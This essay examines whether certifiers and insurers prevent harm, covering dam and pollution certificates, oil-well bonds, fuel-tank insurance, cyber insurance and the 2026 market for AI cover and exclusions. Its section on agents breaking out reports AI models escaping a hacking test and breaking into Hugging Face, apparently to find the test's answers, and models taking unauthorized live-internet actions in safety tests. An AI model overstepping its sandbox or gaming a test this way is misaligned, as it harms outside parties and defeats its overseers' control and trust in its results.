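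Even a large certifier may not have to pay for many years. About 1,500 people are seeking some €600 million from TÜV Süd in a Munich court over the Brumadinho dam collapse, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement by ECCHR, a legal campaign group that supports the victims. Rhein-Zeitung's *Tödliche Umweltkatastrophe* (2026) reports that hearings resumed on December 2, 2026, almost eight years after the collapse, with the court still examining what one of the company's engineers knew.

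### When a certificate carries information

By Edelman's test, a certificate should make a buyer more confident only if good products are more likely to have it than bad ones. In his data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A shopper who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal. A certifier can make many mistakes and still pass this test, as long as it rejects bad products more often than good ones.

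The certificate also has to cover the harm the buyer is worried about and describe the product as it is now. Buyers can learn little from a privacy seal about whether a company will send them junk mail. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful after engineers first assessed its risks, so that assessment described a different system.

When failures are rare, someone must also be able to catch a wrongly issued certificate before an accident. Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*, found that the Brumadinho dam had shown no apparent signs of distress before it collapsed. Watching the dam would not have revealed that its certificate was wrong, but a second engineer could have checked the certificate in 2018 by repeating the stability calculation.

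Even an accurate certificate makes a product safer only if a bad result has consequences for the maker. In Gujarat, plants slightly over the pollution limit mostly went on polluting as before even after they got honest auditors, because the regulator rarely did much about small violations.

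## When has insurance prevented harm, and when has it only paid for it?

Unlike most certifiers, an insurer has to pay when something it has approved goes wrong. It can protect itself by getting customers to take more care, but it can also raise its prices, refuse to cover the danger or help customers fight claims. Insurance probably prevented harm from petrol stations' fuel tanks in Michigan and from small oil producers in Texas, where riskier firms paid more for cover. It seems to have done much less to protect companies from hackers, although some of the demands insurers have made since 2020 may have helped.

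### The argument over insurers as regulators

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can regulate safety better than governments do. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they point out that an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, while a government agency does not. Insurers also learn from claims which precautions work, and they can let customers choose whether to take them. A factory that can install a safety device cheaply will do so to get the discount, while one that would find it very expensive can pay the higher premium.

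Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who are also law professors, replied in 2022 that insurers seldom make their customers safer than they would be without insurance. They accept that insurers fight moral hazard, but think this mostly undoes carelessness that the insurance itself caused. Suppose 100 uninsured factories have 10 fires a year, insurance alone would raise this to 14, and the insurer's inspections bring it down to 11. The inspections prevent three fires a year, but the factories still have one more than they would without insurance.

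There is evidence for both views. Trout mostly sides with Ben-Shahar and Logue, but cites a study by Cohen and Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance. As more drivers in American states bought cover, more people died on the roads. In another study he cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were safer than average to begin with, and then became 30% safer. Both results could easily be true, since most car insurers in the first study could not see how their customers drove.

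Some insurers don't try to prevent harm. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed brokers and underwriters who sold cover against lawsuits over the conduct of company directors. According to Insurance Journal, they found that these insurers neither required companies to take steps to prevent losses nor helped them do so, though the insurers had obvious reasons to do both.

### How a premium can make a small firm careful

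Insurance can improve most on ordinary liability when a firm can't pay the damages it owes. In Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026), a bankruptcy lawyer explains that the public often struggles to recover cleanup costs from oil companies because the companies may have no money left.

The owner of the £10,000 workshop in the earlier example skipped a £500 precaution against a 1% yearly chance of doing £100,000 of damage, because the owner's expected loss was only £100. If the law makes the owner insure against the full £100,000, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims, the premium is £1,000 a year without the precaution and nothing with it, so the owner will spend the £500.

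This works only if the insurer can tell whether the owner has taken the precaution. If it can't, it has to charge the same either way, and the owner saves £500 by doing nothing. He has also lost his £100 incentive to be careful, because the insurer would now pay for everything.

The law also has to require enough cover. With a £20,000 policy, the premium would be only £200 without the precaution. The workshop would still risk losing its own £10,000 to claims above the policy limit, which adds £100 of expected loss. The precaution would save the owner £300, which is less than it costs. He would need more than £40,000 of cover for the precaution to be worth taking.

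Compulsory insurance will also force some firms to close. If the workshop earned only £400 a year, it could afford neither the precaution nor the full premium. But its expected damage of £1,000 a year would exceed its earnings, so on these figures the town would be better off without it.

### Small oil producers in Texas

In 2001 Texas passed a law that made oil and gas producers buy private cover for damage they might not be able to pay for, and many used a bond. If a producer abandons a well without sealing it, the bond company pays the state and can then try to recover the money from the producer, so a bond leaves less moral hazard than ordinary insurance. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the price depended on the producer's ability to cover environmental costs and on its safety record.

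The requirement reached producers at different times, as their yearly licences came up for renewal. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used these differences in timing to separate the requirement's effects from those of other changes, such as in the oil price. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially and their output fell. Most of the lost output moved to larger companies with better records.

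An earlier draft of the paper estimated that the rule immediately pushed about 5% of producers out of business, and that these were mostly small firms and more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Output fell by about 4% among the smallest 80% of the remaining producers. It did not change among the largest 20%, which makes sense if they could already pay for the harm they might do.

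This is probably the best evidence that compulsory cover can reduce harm compared with liability alone. Some of the improvement came from careless firms leaving, and the evidence doesn't show that insurers taught anyone to drill more safely.

The bonds were also small. A producer with 100 wells could satisfy the law with a $250,000 bond, or $2,500 a well, while sealing a well often costs tens of thousands of dollars. Like the £20,000 policy, such a bond leaves most of the possible harm uncovered. In 2020, when demand for oil slumped, 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* describes a wave of abandoned wells and quotes a campaigner who expected taxpayers to pay for sealing them.

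### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

American petrol stations store fuel underground, and before 1990 nearly all the tanks were bare steel, which rusts. Leaks can force a town to close its wells. Fines did not solve the problem. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) explains that small firms could escape a fine by declaring bankruptcy, and that firms ignored rules requiring them to manage their tanks better.

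From the late 1980s, federal rules required tank owners to have $1 million of cover for each leak. Many states set up funds to provide it. These funds typically charged owners $100 a year for each tank, whether it was new or rusty, and raised most of their money from a petrol tax of about one cent a gallon.

Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 tank owners had to buy private insurance. The fund in neighbouring Illinois also became insolvent, but Illinois raised its petrol tax and kept the fund going. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in these two states and in Indiana, which kept its fund throughout. The study's records covered about 236,000 tanks.

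Private insurers charged according to risk. In 2004 one large insurer's prices ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year sooner, which was more than the roughly $2,700 gained by putting the work off for a year.

| | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
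|---|---|---|---|
| **Michigan** (private insurance from mid-1995) | 6.5 | 2.6 | 61% |
| **Illinois** (state fund) | 5.2 | 2.8 | 46% |
| **Indiana** (state fund) | 3.6 | 1.8 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. Yin and colleagues calculate that this difference amounted to about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years, which would have cost an average of $125,000 each to clean up.

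That may overstate the effect of insurance, because Michigan began with more leaks and so had further to fall. If its rate had fallen by 46%, as in Illinois, it would have been 3.5 instead of 2.6. By this comparison, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks, still more than a quarter of those Michigan would otherwise have had.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout the period, and the rest came from sites that closed. Michigan didn't close a larger share of its sites than Illinois did, but the ones it closed had been leakier.

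Owners might also have hidden leaks, since a leak could raise their premiums by 10 to 20%. Yin and colleagues doubt that this explains much. The fine for hiding a leak was $11,000 a day, state inspectors in Michigan and Illinois visited about a third of tanks each year, and buyers normally tested the soil before purchasing a site. Still, the comparison rests on one state's change of policy. Nine other states later closed their funds, and Yin and colleagues hoped someone would repeat the study there.

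The study compares insurance priced according to risk with insurance that isn't. It shows that risk-based prices can undo a lot of moral hazard. But because all the owners had some kind of cover, even a perfect replication couldn't show whether owners with private insurance were more careful than they would have been with none, so it would not answer Abraham and Schwarcz.

### What insurers' records can teach

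Insurers can also prevent harm by sharing what they know. In the mid-1980s, American anaesthetists were paying very high premiums for malpractice insurance, and their professional society started the Closed Claims Project. Insurers let anaesthetists review their files on closed claims to see what had gone wrong.

Many of the worst cases involved breathing. Sometimes the doctor had put the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe, and nobody had noticed in time. In an early review of 1,175 claims from 17 insurers, the anaesthetists judged that better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries. Two devices would have caught 93% of these: a finger clip that measures blood oxygen and a sensor that measures carbon dioxide in the breath. The society soon added both to its standards.

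Claims for death and brain damage then became a smaller share of the total. But the decline had begun in the 1970s, and when the project examined it in 2006, it seemed unrelated to the spread of the two devices. Breathing problems did cause a smaller share of the deaths and brain damage once the devices were in use. A Danish trial randomly assigned 20,802 patients to have the oxygen monitor or not. Doctors with the monitor noticed far more episodes of low oxygen, but their patients did not have significantly fewer complications. Deaths from anaesthesia are so rare that even a trial of this size could easily have missed a benefit.

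The project was very good at suggesting what to fix, but much less good at proving that the fix worked. Its files don't record how many operations went well, so nobody can use them to calculate how risky a technique is. The reviewers also knew how each case had ended, which can make a mistake look more obvious than it was.

American car insurers pool their records and jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. Trout argues that a few large insurers could agree to pay for this far more easily than millions of drivers could. Ben-Shahar and Logue add that the institute rated cars long before the government did, and that insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags.

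Carmakers respond to the tests. In 2012 the institute introduced one in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and just 3 of the first 11 cars did acceptably well. Carmakers then strengthened their designs, but most focused on the driver's side. In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating in this test and crashed them on the passenger's side instead, and only one did as well.

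The number of lives the ratings have saved is harder to estimate. The institute reports that drivers of cars with the top rating in an older frontal test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the lowest rating. This suggests that the test does measure how well a car protects its driver. But government standards were also getting stricter, and carmakers might have made many of the same changes without the ratings.

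For decades the ratings also measured only how well a car protected the people inside it. Heavier cars often protect their occupants better but are more dangerous to everyone else. Ben-Shahar and Logue think liability insurance should counter this in theory, because an insurer that pays for harm to other drivers has a reason to charge more for heavy cars.

### Why cyber insurance disappointed

Cyber insurance grew out of lawsuits. In 2002 California passed a law that made companies report stolen personal data, and customers who learned of thefts began to sue. Insurers offered to cover the legal costs. By 2012 the American government hoped insurers would promote computer security as fire insurers had promoted sprinklers, and it held a meeting of experts on how to help the market grow.

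The cyber insurance market grew, but *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that it did little for security. Insurers relied mainly on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers then based the premium on the company's revenue and industry, so better security saved it little or nothing. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that brokers and clients pressed insurers to keep their checks light, and could go to a competitor if they didn't.

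Some insurers checked applicants' answers only after a loss. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel an Illinois electronics company's policy after a cyberattack. The company had said it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers found that only the firewall was protected this way. The company agreed to give up the policy. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend checking after a loss because it is cheaper than checking every applicant and encourages honest answers. But it doesn't help a company that honestly but mistakenly believes its security is fine.

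Insurers didn't always know what they were covering. They may have to pay for a type of loss the policy never mentions, which is called silent cover. In 2017, destructive software called NotPetya spread around the world and cost the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion. Merck claimed under its ordinary property insurance. Its insurers said the attack was an act of war, which the policies excluded, but a New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023.

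In 2021 New York's insurance regulator told insurers to manage and eliminate silent cyber cover, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Regulators Call on Insurers to Strengthen the Cyber Underwriting Process*. Insurers can hardly charge for such cover when they don't know they have taken on the risk. The instruction was the first state-wide regulation of cyber insurance in the country, according to *Insuring Evolving Technology* (Lubin, 2021).

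### What ransomware changed

In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced an unexpected surge in claims for ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. Claims on stand-alone American cyber policies rose from an average of 42% of premiums over the previous five years to 73% in 2020. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums and began requiring security controls, especially multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness with making such controls standard.

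By 2022 claims had fallen back to about 43% of premiums. That drop doesn't by itself show that the new controls worked, because doubling every premium would have cut the ratio from 73% to 37% even if hackers had done just as much damage as before.

Some direct evidence about which controls help comes from 2023, when the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' questionnaires with their claims. Clients that used automated tools to lock down their computers' settings were almost six times less likely to have had an incident. For multi-factor authentication the figure was only 1.4 times, and it helped only if a company used it everywhere. These figures probably overstate each control's effect, because companies that are careful about one thing tend to be careful about others. They still suggest that multi-factor authentication, the control insurers pushed hardest, was not the most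 useful one.

Insurers might have known this sooner if lawyers had let them keep better records. After a breach, the insurer often supplies a lawyer to direct the investigation, partly so that the findings stay confidential in court. Schwarcz and Wolff report that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, in case customers who sue obtain the information. This may save the insurer and its client money, but without the kind of files the anaesthetists learned from, nobody can tell which safeguards failed.

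Talesh, who interviewed and observed people in the industry, concludes that cyber insurers' security services are largely symbolic and make companies look responsible without improving their data security.

### The insurers' reply

In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout took up Schwarcz and Wolff's argument and asked whether AI insurers would spread good practices or merely shield their customers from liability, which suggests he sees the danger too. His longer article makes a more optimistic case. Cyber insurers as a whole seem to be pricing the risk well enough to make money, and the few that sell very large policies have invested in detailed models and in helping customers prevent attacks. They did not foresee the rise in ransomware but adjusted quickly. Trout also doubts that any other institution is better at foreseeing new dangers, and notes that governments did not predict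 the September 2001 attacks or the long lockdowns of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Some insurers no longer rely on questionnaires alone. Coalition scans its customers' networks from the internet, as a hacker would. It reported that in 2023, customers with one type of Cisco security device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim. An insurer that finds such a device can warn the customer before an attack, but it still can't see most of what happens inside the network.

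These are reasonable points, but profits are a poor measure of safety, because an insurer can make money in a dangerous market if it charges enough. There seems to be no study of cyber insurance like the one on Michigan's tanks, so insurers may have helped more than Schwarcz and Wolff think. Trout accepts that legal manoeuvring is the worst way for insurance to fail. He proposes clearer and stricter rules about who must pay, so that insurers gain less from such manoeuvring and more from preventing harm.

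### When insurers have a reason and a way to help

Insurers can check a fuel tank more cheaply than a computer network, and this is probably the most important difference between the two. A tank's age and construction predict leaks fairly well, and they barely change from day to day. But somebody can undo a network's security in an afternoon by adding one badly configured server. Monitoring can sometimes solve this problem, as it did for the drivers who became 30% safer, but the customer has to agree to be monitored.

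Insurance is also more likely to prevent harm when the danger changes slowly. Rust doesn't adapt to double-walled tanks, so last year's leaks are a good guide to next year's. Past cyberattacks are a less reliable guide because hackers change their methods when companies improve their defences.

To prevent harm, insurers need many claims to learn from, soon after the behaviour that caused them. Many workers fell ill decades after breathing in asbestos, when some of the companies responsible no longer existed. Insurers could not have corrected those companies' behaviour by raising the next year's premium. Inspection can partly make up for a lack of claims, as it does with nuclear plants.

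Finally, losses should be mostly independent of each other. One leaking tank doesn't make tanks in the next town leak, but a fault at a large cloud provider could hit thousands of an insurer's customers at once. In response, cyber insurers have limited how much coverage they sell and excluded some attacks by foreign governments. Many insurers are now excluding AI losses as well, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

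The possibility of a very large loss can also make an insurer work harder. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. He also reports that insurance against rare, large pollution accidents seems to reduce harm, while insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes increases it. But insurers often avoid the risk of very large losses if they can. They withdrew from terrorism cover after 2001, and made serious efforts to model the risk only after the government intervened to keep them in the market.

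On this evidence, insurers should find some AI risks much easier to reduce than others. Even Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers could do reasonably well at reducing crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and may become common enough to yield good data. They are much more doubtful that insurers could reduce the risk of an AI system helping someone carry out a biological attack, since insurers would have few past cases to learn from and no agreed list of precautions to require.

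## Are insurers helping or hindering the adoption of AI?

In 2026 many large American insurers got permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, while a few specialist insurers sold modest amounts of cover for it. Neither seems to have affected adoption much so far. Companies were buying AI rapidly before most insurers had said whether they would cover it, and they have kept buying it since.

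### Permission to leave AI out

Most business policies written before 2026 did not mention AI, which left insurers with silent cover on a large scale.

Many American insurers build their liability policies from standard wording by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. In July 2025 ISO published exclusions for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code or other content. Insurers could attach them to policies from January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three for general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property:

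- **CG 40 47** removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI.
- **CG 40 48** removes only the personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** removes bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

The words "arising out of" in the exclusions could apply broadly. If a builder uses AI only for one estimate, and that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim, according to a researcher quoted in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects many disputes over how far the exclusions reach, and no court has yet decided a leading case.

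The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote an even broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It excludes "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. CSIS points out that a company could lose its cover because the person suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

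In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. Without knowing how often regulators reject other exclusions, we can't tell whether this approval rate is unusual.

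Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, though. AIG obtained one but said it had no current plans to use it. In July 2026 a Verisk executive who had helped write the ISO forms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer who handles coverage disputes told Insurance Journal that this would become clear only as customers renewed their policies, and that some insurers might hold back from using the exclusions for fear of losing business.

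The best available count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to builders and other contractors. By the end of July it had found 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions, up from zero in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were in force. One insurer working in many states can account for dozens of these filings, and a filing need not be attached to any policy. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes 2026) relies on the same count, though its title refers to policies rather than filings.

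Later reports are mixed. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, described most insurers as still silent on AI in September. By November, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. (The article features Testudo, a company that sells AI cover.)

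CSIS also illustrates the retreat with a table of 14 AI dangers and eight types of business insurance, which marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The table is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it predates the ISO forms. It comes from *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, whose members are insurance chief executives, and was adapted from a 2023 fact sheet by the broker Aon. Many of the gaps also have little to do with AI. For example, nobody would expect insurance against employment claims to pay for a product recall, whatever caused it.

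### The nine-part test

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI and concluded that it fails three under traditional insurance models.

| Criterion | What insurers need | The problem with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Randomness** | Losses happen by chance, at a rate someone can estimate | A fault may be systematic, and few companies test their systems well enough to know |
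| **Maximum possible loss** | The worst event is within the insurer's means | *Fails.* Bad code from a widely used model could disrupt many companies |
| **Average loss** | A typical claim is moderate | *Fails.* Regulatory fines and copyright claims can be very large |
| **Frequency** | Enough similar losses to learn from | There are few records, and companies use AI in very different ways, but claims should build up in time |
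| **Information** | The customer doesn't know much more about the risk than the insurer does | *Fails.* Insurers struggle to see how customers use AI or whether they control it |
| **Premiums** | The price covers the claims and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises prices, perhaps too far for small companies |
| **Limits** | The policy pays enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to promise large sums |
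| **Public policy** | Society accepts that this should be insurable | Policies could protect companies that produce harmful or biased content |
| **Law** | The law allows the cover and is reasonably clear | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

Jia and colleagues single out these three failures in their summary of the report, and describe the ratings as subjective and open to debate. CSIS lists the same three in one place, but elsewhere replaces average loss with frequency.

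A risk can fail part of the test and still be insurable. An insurer can handle a large possible loss by capping what it pays each customer. The cap also limits the average claim, but the customer has to pay for any loss above it.

Pricing is still hard when claims vary so much. CSIS cites losses and claims ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's settlement of a copyright case. These are different kinds of failure, though CSIS treats them as the same kind. In another of its examples, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million when criminals impersonated its executives with AI-generated video, but no AI system that Arup had bought went wrong. An insurer would want to price fraud, copyright and bad advice separately, and the claims within each category might then vary less.

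Insurers' lack of information is harder to overcome. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025, it found that their answers mostly reflected opinion, because insurers collected little data on how customers used AI. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. Trout and colleagues contrast this with another survey, in which only one in five businesses claimed to have a mature system for governing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

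There are also early signs of adverse selection. In a survey by Jia and colleagues, the companies that used AI most often, or had already suffered a severe failure, were the most interested in insurance.

### A thousand customers and one model

The maximum loss becomes a serious problem when many customers make claims at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% annual chance of losing $1 million to an AI failure. It expects 10 claims a year, totaling $10 million, whether or not the failures are connected.

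If the failures are independent, the total stays close to that figure. The chance of more than 20 claims in a year is below 0.2%, so the insurer is fairly safe with $20 million in hand. But if all 1,000 customers use the same model, and a single fault would harm every one of them, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other.

Somebody has to put up that money in advance. If investors want an average return of 10% a year for doing so, and we ignore running costs, the two groups of customers would have to pay very different prices:

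| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected claims** | $10 million | $10 million |
| **Money needed in hand** | $20 million | $1 billion |
| **Supplied by investors** | $9.1 million | $900 million |
| **Premium per customer** | $10,900 | $100,000 |

Few companies would pay $100,000 to insure against an average loss of $10,000. Signing up more customers doesn't help, because 2,000 customers of the same model would need $2 billion. Spreading them equally over three unrelated models helps only a little, because the insurer would then have about a 3% chance each year of owing at least $333 million.

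Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments of AI, according to Trout and colleagues, so a fault in one company's model could cause losses at many businesses at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

But the example assumes that a fault harms everyone who uses the model, which is unlikely. A model that gives bad medical advice may still write good marketing copy. If the fault harmed only one customer in 20, the insurer would owe $50 million. So far insurers have little evidence for estimating how widely a fault would spread. The nearest precedent is in ordinary software, where a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted businesses around the world in 2024.

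Although Trout and colleagues want insurers to cover AI, they recommend that insurers exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure at the company supplying the model. The exclusion is sensible for insurers, but it would leave customers without cover for the failure that would affect the most of them at once.

### What companies can buy

Affirmative cover is insurance for a risk named in the policy. Several companies now sell it for AI, and their policies pay out under quite different conditions.

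Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy called aiSure that insures an AI model's performance. Munich Re and the customer agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and Munich Re pays if the model misses it. The customer can claim for losses to its own business without anyone suing first. Munich Re's experts examine the model beforehand and use its error rate to set the price. The company has insured an AI mortgage-screening tool this way. The arrangement is similar to the old one between boiler owners and their insurers.

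Armilla's policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers legal costs and damages when a model makes errors, produces made-up facts or otherwise underperforms. It also covers some breaches of regulations. The limit is $25 million per customer. Testudo, which entered the market in January 2026, covers lawsuits over generative AI.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million in coverage and has the most demanding inspection. Customers must be certified against AIUC's own standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators test their systems every quarter. The voice-generation company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026.

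Other insurers have added AI to policies they already sell. CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven types of insurance in June 2026, and underwriters at Beazley now ask customers structured questions about how they govern AI. AXA XL, a large commercial insurer, has offered an addition to its cyber policy since October 2024. It pays for corrupted training data, use of material without the right permissions, and some breaches of the EU's AI Act, but not for intentional or grossly negligent acts. It is meant for companies that run their own models, so it may be no use to a business that only subscribes to ChatGPT.

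These policies mostly cover poor reliability and legal trouble. A Munich Re customer learns that someone with money at stake has measured the model's error rate. That is useful, but the error rate is little guide to whether the model could help a criminal attack somebody else.

The market is also small. Jia and colleagues cite a Deloitte forecast that AI insurance could be worth $4.7 billion a year worldwide by 2032. Anthropic took in more than three times that in one quarter of 2026.

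### Who covers the developers?

The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the policy, reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. That is six times the largest limit AIUC offers, but only a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay to settle one copyright case. OpenAI faces copyright claims from the New York Times and a group of authors, and a lawsuit from the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide.

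CSIS reports that Anthropic agreed to pay its settlement from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it covers. A captive can make it easier to plan for a loss and buy reinsurance. But the developer still supplies the captive's money, so no outsider checks the developer's work unless a reinsurer insists on it.

Developers pass much of the remaining risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. If a company spends $200,000 a year on OpenAI's models and one of them causes a $5 million loss, the company can recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. Developers offer to protect business customers from some copyright claims, but not from claims over injuries, discrimination or fraud.

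If a company deploys AI, the developer's contract and the company's own insurance policy may therefore both exclude the same loss. Large companies can absorb some of this risk, but small ones may not be able to and have less chance of negotiating better terms.

### After the agents broke out

Insurers had new reasons to worry in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it was an outsider in the sense used earlier. It asked OpenAI for a full record of what the models had done and for $100 million of computing power to help defend the wider community. By August OpenAI had not agreed.

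In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. Insurers could learn from results like these without waiting for claims, although test conditions can differ a lot from ordinary use.

There is little sign yet that the break-ins led any insurer to change its terms, perhaps because they caused no substantial losses. CSIS says insurers responded with more exclusions, citing mainly Verisk's confirmation that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. But Verisk confirmed this on July 10, eleven days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, so it can't have been responding to that disclosure. Insurers had evidently already begun to worry about agents.

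They could still affect prices. Criminals used to need a skilled team to run a ransomware attack, so attacking small companies was often not worth the effort. If an agent can do the team's work almost for free, an insurer can no longer assume that its smaller customers are safe. Insurers also can't easily test the most capable models, because developers restrict access to some of them. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June that this leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

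For a company that buys AI agents, the immediate problem is how its existing insurance policies are worded. After the Hugging Face break-in, a group of security officers advised others to check how their cyber and professional policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the insurer might not pay for losses an agent causes.

### Have companies waited for insurance?

CSIS argues in a paper that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is "effectively prohibited", and that AI exclusions will therefore slow adoption. The paper's best example is the 2012 sanctions, which cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports required that insurance, so the tankers couldn't unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. The paper recommends independent verification bodies, which its sponsor, Fathom, promotes.

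The survey by Jia and colleagues is often cited as evidence that companies want AI insurance. In February 2025 they questioned 600 people involved in buying insurance for businesses in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for AI cover, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. Jia and colleagues found this willingness surprisingly high and advised caution, since saying yes in a survey doesn't commit anyone to paying.

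The survey can't show that a lack of insurance stops companies from using AI, because it included only companies that already used it. When asked what made AI hard to introduce, 36.5% named a shortage of skilled staff and 34.2% named problems with data. The list of obstacles didn't include insurance, so we don't know how many companies would have chosen it.

In a different survey, some 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors. Trout and colleagues write that it is "no coincidence" that so many companies also want insurance. The two could well be connected, but a company worried about errors may mainly want a system that makes fewer of them. A hospital, for example, would still have to deal with a wrong diagnosis after its insurer had paid.

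Meanwhile, Trout and colleagues themselves report that businesses' spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, cites a McKinsey figure that 88% of organisations now use AI regularly. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. If a lack of explicit cover held companies back, it did not hold them back much, though adoption might have been even faster with such cover.

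A better objection to this evidence is that much of the growth happened while companies had silent cover, and many of them thought they were protected. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60% of medium-sized and large companies believed their existing policies covered generative AI. Cover that insurers never meant to sell may have reassured them. If so, exclusions could slow adoption even though the lack of explicit cover did not.

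The figures for 2026 are a first, rough test of this. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, compared with 144% the quarter before. The slowdown came after the first exclusions took effect, but growth of 47% in three months doesn't suggest a shortage of willing buyers. Data on contractors are more informative, because nearly all of the filings that Trades Coverage counted were for types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. In a 2026 survey by ServiceTitan, which sells software to contractors, 38% reported a measurable business impact from AI, up from 17% the year before, but many of them may not have noticed the exclusions yet.

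Some experts expect the gap to close without much help. Kenneth Abraham, who doubts that insurers usually make their customers safer, argued with Catherine Sharkey in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. But John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

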